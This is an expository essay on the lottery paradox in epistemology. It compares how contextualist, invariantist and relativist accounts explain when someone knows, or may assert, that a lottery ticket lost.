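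Baumann thinks DeRose's version of this solution is incomplete. Anna's belief that she can't afford a safari is sensitive. If she could afford one, it would most likely be because she had a better job or had saved more, and she would know that. So a rule requiring sensitivity doesn't seem to explain why she stops counting as knowing that she can't afford one. The Bulls case raises a similar problem. DeRose wants it to be true by every standard that if a person doesn't know her ticket lost, she doesn't know from the newspaper that the Bulls won. But her belief about the Bulls would be sensitive too.

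Another wording of DeRose's rule suggests an answer for the safari. It says that a claim about knowledge expands the range of relevant possibilities to include close ones in which the facts the claim concerns are different. When the colleague asks about the ticket, the range expands to include possibilities in which Anna won. In those, she would still think she couldn't afford a safari, and she would be wrong. So if knowledge requires her to be right throughout the range, she knows neither that her ticket lost nor that she can't afford a safari. This answer doesn't work for the Bulls, since they would still have won, and the newspaper would still have reported it, if her ticket had won. Baumann also notes that DeRose is reluctant to describe lotteries in terms of these ranges, partly because winning would have to count as a remote possibility. Baumann's doubt therefore seems justified, at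 least until DeRose explains what raises the standard for the other belief.

In his 2004 paper, Baumann gave a different contextualist solution, which doesn't preserve closure in every context. He suggested that by strict standards, a person can know something only if her epistemic position could have been better or worse. For example, someone who wants to know whether there is milk in the fridge can look carefully, glance inside or not look at all. Baumann thinks that a ticket-holder who understands the lottery can do nothing to improve or worsen her position. So if she has studied her finances, she can know by strict standards that she will never be rich, but not that her ticket will lose. By looser standards she can know both. However, if the draw has already happened, she can improve her position by looking up the result, so his condition doesn't seem to explain why she can't know before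 she looks.

### Why the change of standard seems unsatisfying

When the colleague mentions the ticket, Anna may feel that she had overlooked something, not that the standard for "know" has changed. Benton observes that thinking about the lottery can seem to reveal what was true all along. If Anna's ability to afford a safari always depended on the draw, a sceptic can say that she never knew, and that she spoke too confidently because she wasn't thinking about her ticket. The contextualist can reply that Anna's first answer was true by the standard that applied when she gave it, just as someone who calls a road flat isn't refuted when a surveyor finds small bumps. But people accept this more easily about "flat" than about "know", since they tend to hear "I know" and a later "I don't know" as conflicting.

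Benton sets out a different objection from Hawthorne. Suppose Joe has 5,000 friends and knows enough about each one's finances to know, by the standards of a relaxed conversation, that none of them can afford a safari this year. Each friend has one ticket in a lottery with 5,001 tickets, and a stranger has the other one, which happens to be the winner. We are discussing Joe's friends somewhere else and have never heard of the lottery, so nothing has raised our standard. Joe deduces of each friend that he or she will lose. If he may combine these conclusions, then "Joe knows that none of his friends will win" is true in our conversation, though the probability that none of them will win is only 1 in 5,001. If Joe has seen who holds the tickets, he can even deduce that the stranger will win. Hawthorne thinks it would be crazy if, in any conversation, "know" expressed a relation that Joe could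 have to these conclusions.

A contextualist can't reply that the lottery raises the standard for knowledge, because the people ascribing knowledge to Joe aren't thinking about the lottery. Benton reports that Hawthorne sketches a further rule that would change what "know" expresses often enough to avoid the result, but notes that it requires "hyperactive context-shifting". A simpler reply is to deny that Joe can combine what he knows about each of 5,000 people into knowledge about all of them, which means rejecting multi-premise closure, as DeRose does in *The Appearance of Ignorance*.

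Baumann thinks that DeRose is right to reject the strongest form of closure, on which we know whatever we competently deduce from several things we know, and gives an example without lotteries. Daniel is very good at recognising dachshunds. He has seen 5,000 animals and called each of them a dachshund, and he was right about all but one, an extremely rare "dachsfox". It seems wrong to deny that he knew of each of the 4,999 real dachshunds that it was one. But small doubts about each of them add up, so he may not know that all 4,999 were dachshunds. Anyone who accepts this has an answer to Hawthorne. Contextualists can still say that Anna knows she has lost if she knows she can't afford a safari, because that deduction has only one uncertain premise. But they can no longer say that their view preserves closure in its strongest form.

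### When should "It lost" be acceptable?

Contextualists can easily explain why Anna shouldn't say "It lost" if the stakes are high. On Lewis's view, people must not ignore a possibility if the person they are discussing gives it, or should give it, a high enough degree of belief. When a mistake would be disastrous, even a low degree of belief can be enough. He adds that some possibilities are still too far-fetched to matter. A jury may ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless, say, the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog-trainer. Anna's chance of winning is tiny, but it would be reasonable not to ignore it if she is about to throw away a ticket that may be worth $5 million.

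When there is no prize, the stakes don't make the standard high. But asking whether Anna's ticket won still makes her chance of winning salient, her winning would still resemble some other ticket's winning, and her belief that it lost is still insensitive. So Cohen, Lewis and DeRose can all say that she shouldn't assert "It lost" even in a lottery held just for fun. Contextualism can therefore explain both the bank and lottery cases by the general claim that speakers may assert only what they know by the standard of their own conversation. But the two cases share an explanation only at this general level, because the cheque raises the standard in the bank case and something else raises it in the lottery case.

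If Anna can know by ordinary standards that she has lost, she should also meet the standard for saying so in some conversations, such as the one at lunch before the colleague mentions the ticket. But nobody there has any reason to talk about the lottery, and the standard is supposed to rise once somebody does. The contextualist norm may therefore permit "It lost" mostly in conversations where nobody would want to say it.

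Yet people do say such things after somebody has mentioned winning. In an example from Baumann's 2004 paper, a man suggests calling off the summer plans because he has bought lottery tickets and may be a multi-millionaire by Friday. His companion answers, "C'mon – you know that you won't win the lottery!" Baumann thinks this can be true by loose standards, which he expects people to use when they need to act soon or are thinking about practical matters. If so, "You won't win" should be assertable here too, as it seems to be when Lucy says it to Miriam. But Cohen's account and the Rule of Sensitivity would both lead us to expect a high standard here, because the man has just made the possibility of winning very salient and his companion has explicitly said that the man knows he won't win.

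DeRose can say that the conversation overrides his rule, and Lewis can say that the companion is asking the man to ignore a possibility that would get in the way of their plans. Either reply would make "You won't win" acceptable when somebody is taking a remote chance too seriously, and would fit the idea that ordinary standards are low enough for people to know that they will lose. But Williamson's friend, who says "Your ticket did not win" a few minutes before the announcement, also ignores a remote chance. A contextualist who wants to allow the first remark and forbid the second has to explain why the standard stays low when two people are planning their summer but not when they are waiting idly for a result neither cares about.

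## How do invariantists explain the lottery case?

Invariantists have to say whether the ticket-holder knows that she has lost, and their answer can't depend on who is describing her. This means they can't say that the standard for "know" goes up when somebody mentions the ticket. Hawthorne sorts invariantists into three groups. *Sceptical invariantists* think that knowledge requires so much that people hardly ever have it. *Simple moderate invariantists* think that most everyday claims to knowledge are true, and that stakes don't affect what anybody knows. *Sensitive moderate invariantists*, or subject-sensitive invariantists, agree that most of these claims are true, but think that a person can lose knowledge when her practical situation changes.

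The table compares who knows what, according to each view, with the judgements about assertion that philosophers such as DeRose want to explain. Simple moderate invariantists have two rows because they disagree with each other about lottery tickets.

| | "The bank will be open", trivial errand | "The bank will be open", cheque may bounce | "It lost", no prize | "It lost", valuable ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
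| Usual judgement about asserting it | proper | improper | improper | improper |
| Sceptical | not known | not known | not known | not known |
| Simple moderate, odds can give knowledge | known | known | known | known |
| Simple moderate, odds can't | known | known | not known | not known |
| Subject-sensitive, stakes alone | known | not known | known | not known |

If people may assert all and only what they know, "known" should appear exactly where "proper" does. That doesn't happen in any row, so every invariantist has to add something or reject one of the judgements.

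### Sceptical invariantism

Sceptics can easily explain what is wrong with asserting "It lost". The speaker might have won, and sceptics hold that any such possibility rules out knowledge, whatever the prize and however many tickets there are. Sceptics can also accept closure, because on their view people know neither that they have lost the lottery nor that they can't afford a safari.

But the sceptic must also deny that the newspaper reader knows the Bulls won, so under the knowledge norm the reader shouldn't say that they did. Nearly all assertion is then improper, and the sceptic has no explanation of why "It lost", said of a lottery ticket, sounds worse than the rest.

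A sceptic could reply that people exaggerate when they say they know things. Jonathan Schaffer has compared "I know" to "I'm dying of thirst", an exaggeration so familiar that nobody considers its literal meaning. MacFarlane (2004), in *The Assessment Sensitivity of Knowledge Attributions*, objects that a thirsty person will readily admit that she isn't literally dying, whereas nobody answers a sceptic by saying she didn't mean she literally *knew* she had hands. He makes a similar point about loose talk. If a driver says his tank holds 15 gallons and somebody finds 14.5 in the manual, he will explain that he was rounding up, but people don't defend "I know where my car is" that way.

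Perhaps people are mistaken about how much they know. MacFarlane doesn't think we can dismiss this view just because it implies that even the clearest examples of knowledge aren't knowledge. If somebody had secretly replaced every emerald on earth with a good synthetic in 1750, all the clearest examples of emeralds would have been fakes. But he asks how "know" could have acquired such a demanding meaning when almost everybody uses it less strictly, and why people who have followed a sceptic's argument go straight back to claiming knowledge.

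Sceptics also need to explain which assertions are reasonable. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) describes how Philo of Larissa, the last sceptical head of Plato's Academy, answered the same question about action. Philo held that nobody knows anything, but that a person can reasonably act on a sufficiently persuasive impression, and needs more evidence when more is at stake. A sceptic who said this about assertion could explain the bank case. But she could no longer object to "It lost" because the speaker doesn't know it, since she would be letting people assert many things they don't know. If she measured persuasiveness by the risk of error, the odds on the ticket would be more persuasive than the newspaper. She could instead keep the knowledge norm and say, as Leite does about relaxed conversations, that people often don't insist on it. Then she would have to explain why they excuse the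 newspaper reader but not the ticket-holder.

### If the ticket-holder knows

Hill and Schechter defend a simple moderate invariantism on which people can gain knowledge from the odds. In one of their examples, Dan is working out whether he can afford a sailboat and says he had better allow for the possibility of winning the lottery. His friend Jerry tells him to get serious, because they both know that he isn't going to win. Jerry claims outright to know this, whereas Lucy, who told Miriam much the same thing, could admit that she didn't know it. Hill and Schechter think that people have conversations like Dan and Jerry's all the time.

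On this view, Dan can know that he can't afford the boat, deduce that he won't win, and know that too. Its defenders must then explain why people so often deny such knowledge. Hill and Schechter attribute these denials to parity reasoning, which they consider fallacious, and suspect that people also compare lottery beliefs with the clearest cases of knowledge, such as simple arithmetic or what is in front of them. The comparison can't explain much by itself, since people also say they know a basketball score they read in a newspaper, and that isn't much like simple arithmetic either.

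They also explain why people find the fallacy tempting. Most deductions people think about have only a few premises, each very likely to be true. If two premises each have a probability of 0.98, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.96, so knowing the premises is normally enough to know the conclusion. People then assume this works for any number of premises and overlook how small risks add up.

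Hawthorne also objects to the view that a ticket holder can know her ticket lost. It seems plain that there is a chance it won, and "She knows it lost, but there's a chance it won" sounds close to a contradiction. Hill and Schechter answer that "chance" has two meanings here. It can mean that what she knows leaves the possibility open, in which case we must decide whether she knows she has lost before we can say whether there is a chance. It can also mean a probability, such as one in ten million, which they think is compatible with knowing. Turri and Friedman's surveys support this general point, but only when Ellen had seen the broadcast.

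If the ticket-holder knows in every case that the ticket will lose, the improper assertions must be improper for some reason other than ignorance. Hill and Schechter appeal to their principle about what hearers need to know. Under that principle, Carol shouldn't tell Mary that her ticket will lose when Mary is thinking of selling it. Dan can ignore his ticket, because it makes almost no difference to whether he will have the money, but Mary can't ignore hers. One can therefore know something without being entitled to rely on it for every purpose. For example, Jill has just seen someone in Providence who looks exactly like Jack and who smiled when she waved. She feels sure that she knows Jack isn't in New York, but she wouldn't stake her children's lives on it.

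This explains the cheque and the valuable ticket, but it doesn't explain why a player in a lottery with no prize should avoid flat-out assertion. Anyone who shares DeRose's judgement about that lottery will think the explanation leaves out the case that most needed explaining.

### If she doesn't know, but other people know ordinary things

Other simple moderate invariantists can say that newspapers and visits to the bank give people knowledge but lottery odds never do. This fits three of the four judgements in the table. The exception is the man with the cheque, who knows that the bank will be open but shouldn't say so. Turri's suggestion that he would be giving a guarantee is one way to explain why he shouldn't.

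The difficulty comes from closure, the principle that we know whatever we competently deduce from what we know. Hawthorne imagines someone who bought a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery a month ago and is looking at travel guides in a bookshop. She thinks, "I won't have enough money to go on safari next year," and chooses the guide to local destinations. Her choice is sensible, and she seems to know that she won't have the money. If winning would give her the money, she can deduce that she won't win.

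Fantl and McGrath (2009), in *Critical Study of John Hawthorne, Knowledge and Lotteries*, consider the reply that the ticket holder doesn't know she won't be able to afford the safari, because her ticket gives her a special reason to think she might. This wouldn't be scepticism, since people without tickets would know as much as ever. Hawthorne, following Vogel, answers that holding a ticket isn't special. Leaving a car in the street is like entering a lottery whose "winners" lose their cars, and whether someone lives until next year is like a lottery too. If nobody can know the outcome of a lottery from the odds, it is hard to see how people know where their cars are.

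An invariantist could give up closure, as Dretske and Nozick did. Or she could follow Greenough and argue that car theft isn't much like a lottery, since all the thieves may be in another neighbourhood tonight. But Greenough's argument doesn't help with DeRose's newspaper lottery, where an invariantist who keeps closure must say either that a reader can know her copy isn't the misprinted one, or that the reader doesn't know the score.

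### Can "I know" be true but sound false?

If the man with the cheque knows that the bank will be open, invariantists need to explain why it sounds false when he says he knows. Rysiew (2005), in *Contesting Contextualism*, distinguishes what a sentence means from what a speaker conveys by saying it. A person who says "I know who's leading the NBA in scoring" may be telling you that you can take her word for it. More generally, saying "I know" conveys that the speaker's epistemic position is good enough for the purposes of the conversation. In the bank case, as Black also says, "I know" would suggest that the man can rule out the change of hours his wife has mentioned. He may still know that the bank will be open, because on this account he need only rule out the possibilities that people normally consider likely.

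DeRose objects that the man's actual answer, "I don't know", would then be false, and that people don't normally say false things to communicate true ones. Rysiew replies that speakers don't keep track of the difference between what their words mean and what they convey. The man wants to convey that he can't rule out a change of hours, and doesn't notice that he has said something false.

MacFarlane objects that if saying something true might mislead people, that is a reason to keep quiet, not to deny it. Before a team has played any games, it would be true but misleading to say that it has won all its games, but nobody would say for that reason that it hasn't. This comparison is a little unfair to Rysiew, because "It hasn't won all its games" would also mislead people, by suggesting a defeat, whereas "I don't know" gives the man's wife the right idea.

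MacFarlane also objects that Rysiew's account doesn't extend to what people say about others. The objection targets Rysiew's observation that someone who says "It'll be open" already represents himself as knowing it, so adding "I know" must be meant to convey something more. That observation applies only to what people say about themselves, but Rysiew notes that his general account doesn't depend on it. Whoever the speaker is describing, a hearer can ask why he would say "He knows" of someone who couldn't answer the doubts that had just come up.

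A simple moderate invariantist could say the same about the lottery. If the ticket-holder says "I know it lost", people will take her to mean that she can rule out having won, which is the possibility they are discussing. But right after a conversation about misprints, DeRose's newspaper reader can say that she knows the Bulls won, even though she can't rule out a misprint. And if "I know it lost" sounds wrong because "I know" suggests that the ticket-holder can rule out having won, then "It lost" should sound better than it does.

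In *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, Brown (2008) extends her own pragmatic account to the plain assertion "The bank is open on Saturday", which she thinks also suggests that the man can rule out unlikely errors. This explanation relies mostly on the practical problem, and players in a lottery with no prize don't have one.

### Selling a ticket for a penny

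Hawthorne's argument for subject-sensitive invariantism begins with an example of bad reasoning. You paid a dollar for a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize, and somebody offers you a cent for it. You reason that the ticket will lose, so you will get nothing if you keep it and a cent if you sell it, and therefore you should sell. The conclusion follows, but the reasoning is terrible because the ticket has an expected value of $5,000/10,000, or 50 cents.

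Hawthorne explains the mistake by saying that you don't know that the ticket will lose. He proposes that a person may use something as a premise in deciding what to do if and only if she knows it. The woman in the bookshop has the same kind of ticket, but her reasoning about the safari is fine, so she must know that she won't have the money. By closure, she can also know that her ticket will lose. You don't know this about yours, although the odds are the same, because ignoring the chance of winning would make your choice worse but not hers.

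Stanley (2005), in the *Introduction* to *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, likewise argues that what someone knows at a given time depends partly on her practical interests. In the bank case, because of the cheque, the man no longer knows that the bank will be open and so, given the knowledge norm, has no right to say that it will be.

The two pieces of reasoning could be explained more simply, without mentioning knowledge, if a person may ignore a chance whenever it is too small to affect her decision. Fantl and McGrath report that Hawthorne finds this explanation tempting but rejects it because he thinks if someone knows something, there is no chance for her that it is false. Suppose the chance of winning were the same for you and for the woman in the bookshop. Since you don't know that you will lose, she wouldn't know it either, and by closure she wouldn't know that she can't afford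 a safari. To avoid that result, Hawthorne has to say that the chance itself is different in the two cases.

Fantl and McGrath find it highly implausible that the stakes could affect how likely something is. If someone offers you a large bet that a die will come up six, that doesn't make a six any less likely. They add that a person ought to be willing to bet at any odds on something that had no chance of being false, and Hawthorne admits that he wouldn't bet at any odds even on the law of non-contradiction. They suggest that subject-sensitive invariantists should accept that people can know things that have some chance of being false, as long as the chance is too small to matter to what they are deciding.

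Weatherson changes the view in another way. He thinks people lose knowledge when they face long odds, whether or not the stakes are high. He knows what he had for breakfast, but he wouldn't bet on it at a billion to one. If you sell your ticket for a cent, you give up a possible $5,000, which is 500,000 times as much, when the odds against winning are only 9,999 to one, so you can't treat it as settled that the ticket will lose. Weatherson observes that views of this kind had few defenders for many years but have attracted more since 2020, and he lists six works published or forthcoming around 2023 and 2024.

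### When the ticket is worth nothing

If the lottery has no prize, a player who is offered a penny for her ticket should take it. "It will lose, so I'll get nothing by keeping it" is good reasoning in this case, and her practical situation gives us no reason to deny that she knows the ticket will lose. So if stakes are the only practical factor that matters, she can properly assert "It lost". Subject-sensitive invariantism then has the same trouble with DeRose's no-prize lottery as the moving threshold did.

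Hawthorne's principle also makes the size of the lottery matter more than it should. With a $5,000 prize and 20 million tickets, each ticket has an expected value of one fortieth of a cent. The holder could sensibly sell hers for a penny, and would lose nothing by treating it as a loser. On Hawthorne's principle, she could know that it will lose, but someone who gets the same offer for a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery doesn't know that hers will. DeRose and Williamson think adding tickets makes no difference, and Ebert and colleagues found it made hardly any difference to whether people ascribed knowledge.

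Hawthorne therefore also considers what the person herself is thinking about. Parity reasoning can make it seem to her that, for all she knows, her ticket has won, and he suggests that this thought may be enough to remove her knowledge. It might do so by shaking her confidence, by weakening her justification, or simply because thinking that she doesn't know is incompatible with knowing. He cautiously prefers the first explanation. Fantl and McGrath agree that the other two aren't plausible, but they don't think that the first explains much, because it concerns her confidence and the question was whether the odds put her in a position to know that she has lost.

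Lois, from Turri and Friedman's first survey, is a good test of whether loss of confidence explains the lottery case. She isn't worried at all, yet hardly anyone said she knew the ticket was a loser. Williamson's friend sounds just as confident when he says "Your ticket did not win". If loss of confidence were the problem, he could improve his assertion by not thinking about the draw.

Weatherson's theory may do better, because he counts theoretical questions among a person's interests. He thinks that a person doesn't know something if she begins an inquiry in which she shouldn't take it for granted because it might be false. Suppose a player in the no-prize lottery idly wonders who won. She shouldn't begin by crossing herself off the list, since she has equally good reason to cross off everyone else. So one could say she doesn't know that she lost, even though nothing practical depends on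 it. But it is less clear what to say if she wonders only about her own ticket. A newspaper reader who wonders whether the Bulls won can't take the answer for granted either, but she can settle the question by looking at the score. We still need to know why the player can't settle hers by considering the odds.

### Talking about someone else's stakes

Suppose the two strangers discussing the man with the cheque also saw the bank open on that Saturday two weeks ago. Subject-sensitive invariantism implies that it would still be false for them to say "He knows it'll be open." Stanley thinks it does sound false, and counts this against contextualism. He also thinks that a woman who doesn't realise her cheque might bounce still has high stakes, and so doesn't know that the bank will be open.

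The explanation is more awkward when applied to what the strangers may say about the bank. They have nothing at stake, so they know that the bank will be open and may say so flatly. They could therefore say, "It'll be open tomorrow. We know that, and he has exactly the same evidence, but he doesn't know it." This would be true and properly asserted, but it sounds absurd.

The lottery case is a further problem for explanations that appeal only to stakes. Mary is thinking of selling her ticket for a penny, and two passers-by with no stake in the ticket are talking about her. If only the stakes keep Mary from knowing that her ticket lost, the passers-by can know it and say so. But "Her ticket lost" sounds no better from a passer-by who has only the odds to go on than "My ticket lost" does from Mary.

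The view also has trouble with speakers who have more at stake than the person they are discussing. In Cohen's airport case, Mary and John say that Smith doesn't know the plane stops in Chicago, but on this view he should count as knowing, because he has so little at stake. Fantl and McGrath note that it would be odd for Mary and John to say that they don't know whether it stops there, but that if it does, Smith knows. Stanley replies that they really want to say that Smith wouldn't know if he were in their situation, which is true. Hawthorne suggests that people project their own doubts onto others. MacFarlane warns that this could help contextualists too. When people call their own earlier knowledge claims false, invariantists usually treat this as evidence that the standard never changed, but projection would explain it just as well.

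A person's stakes can also change, so a subject-sensitive invariantist may have to accept "I knew my ticket would lose until you offered me a penny for it." Fantl and McGrath reply that other theories lead to odd sentences too. A man looking at a real barn may have to say that he knows it is one but wouldn't if there were fakes nearby. But the offer of a penny, unlike nearby fakes, doesn't make anyone more likely to be wrong. Fantl and McGrath themselves find it deeply counterintuitive that someone could gain or lose knowledge by tearing up or writing a large cheque.

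### Brown's objections

Hawthorne's principle is that people may rely on whatever they know, and only on what they know. He needs the first half to conclude that you don't know your ticket will lose, and the second to conclude that the woman in the bookshop does know. Brown argues that both halves are false.

Against the second, she describes a woman who leaves her office at noon because the online timetable lists an express at 12.20. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, which happens to list the same train. The woman is right by luck, so she doesn't know that the train will run. But surely she may rely on its running. If her partner found out about the hacker, he wouldn't tell her that she should have left earlier. Hawthorne and Stanley say that the woman reasons improperly but isn't to blame, much as Williamson excuses the person who mistakes foam for snow. Brown thinks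 that there is nothing wrong with the woman's reasoning.

Brown challenges the assumption that people may rely on whatever they know by describing a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and found that his left kidney was diseased. That afternoon, with the patient on the operating table, she stops to check his notes. A student asks whether she even knows which kidney it is. A nurse answers that of course she does, but that she shouldn't operate without checking, because it would be terrible to remove the wrong one. Similarly, Liz knows that she was born in England, but she would be foolish to bet her home on it to win £1, or to bet £3 on it to win a tiny fraction of a penny.

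Defenders of the principle could say that the surgeon and Liz lose their knowledge. Brown objects that this assumes subject-sensitive invariantism, which the principle was supposed to support. It would also mean that Liz no longer knows where she was born because someone offered her a silly bet for £3. Weatherson would have to accept this consequence if she took the offer seriously. Hawthorne and Stanley reply instead that Liz may rely on what she knows, but that her willingness to take such bets is a bad trait that will get her into trouble when she only thinks she knows. Brown answers that if such occasions are common, Liz doesn't know where she was born, and if they are rare, a trait that occasionally costs her £3 is hardly a vice.

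Fantl and McGrath defend only the claim that people may rely on what they know, so the hacked timetable is no problem for them. They argue that if you know your car battery is dead, you have a reason to believe the headlights won't work, even though there is a slight chance that you are wrong about the battery. They also think that anything good enough to be a reason for believing something is good enough to be a reason for doing something. So if Mary and John know that the plane stops in Chicago, they have an excellent reason to board without checking.

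A simple moderate invariantist could reply that the risk of a mistake outweighs this reason. But then Mary and John would have to think something like, "It stops in Chicago. On the other hand, it may not, and if it doesn't, which it does, we'll be in trouble." Once something is among a person's reasons, she takes it for granted and asks how important it is, rather than weighing it against the chance that it's false. The surgeon would seem just as confused if she thought, "It's the left kidney, but it might not be, so I'd better look."

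This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that the surgeon knows. But what the nurse says sounds natural, and Rose and colleagues found that stakes made very little difference to whether people said that Bob knew the bank would be open. Fantl and McGrath conclude only that if knowledge is compatible with some chance of error, whether a person knows something can depend on their practical situation. They also say that many philosophers reasonably find this harder to accept than some unexplained mistakes in how people talk about knowledge.

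Brown proposes instead that how strong an epistemic position one needs to rely on something depends on the situation. It may be weaker than knowledge when little is at stake and stronger when a lot is at stake. On this view, the man with the cheque knows that the bank will be open but needs better grounds to rely on it. Her proposal would also explain why you shouldn't sell your ticket for a penny, whether or not you know that it will lose. If assertion works in the same way, though, a player in a lottery with no prize should be free to say "It lost", because the least demanding standard would apply.

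### Relativism

MacFarlane proposes a third option besides contextualism and invariantism. On his *relativism*, whether a claim to know something is true depends on the standard that applies to whoever is assessing it, which may differ from that of the speaker or the person said to know. When somebody mentions thieves, people back down, like the car owner in Vogel's example, and call their earlier claim to know false rather than true by a lower standard. MacFarlane thinks they are right to take it back but did nothing irresponsible by making it. In his view, a person who asserts something undertakes either to defend it against any appropriate challenge, by the standard that applies at the time of the challenge, or to withdraw it. This fits Anna, who says she can't afford a safari and backs down when her colleague notices her lottery ticket. But a relativist still has to explain what raises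 the standard when the ticket has no prize, and why it stays low enough for Jerry to tell Dan that they both know he won't win.
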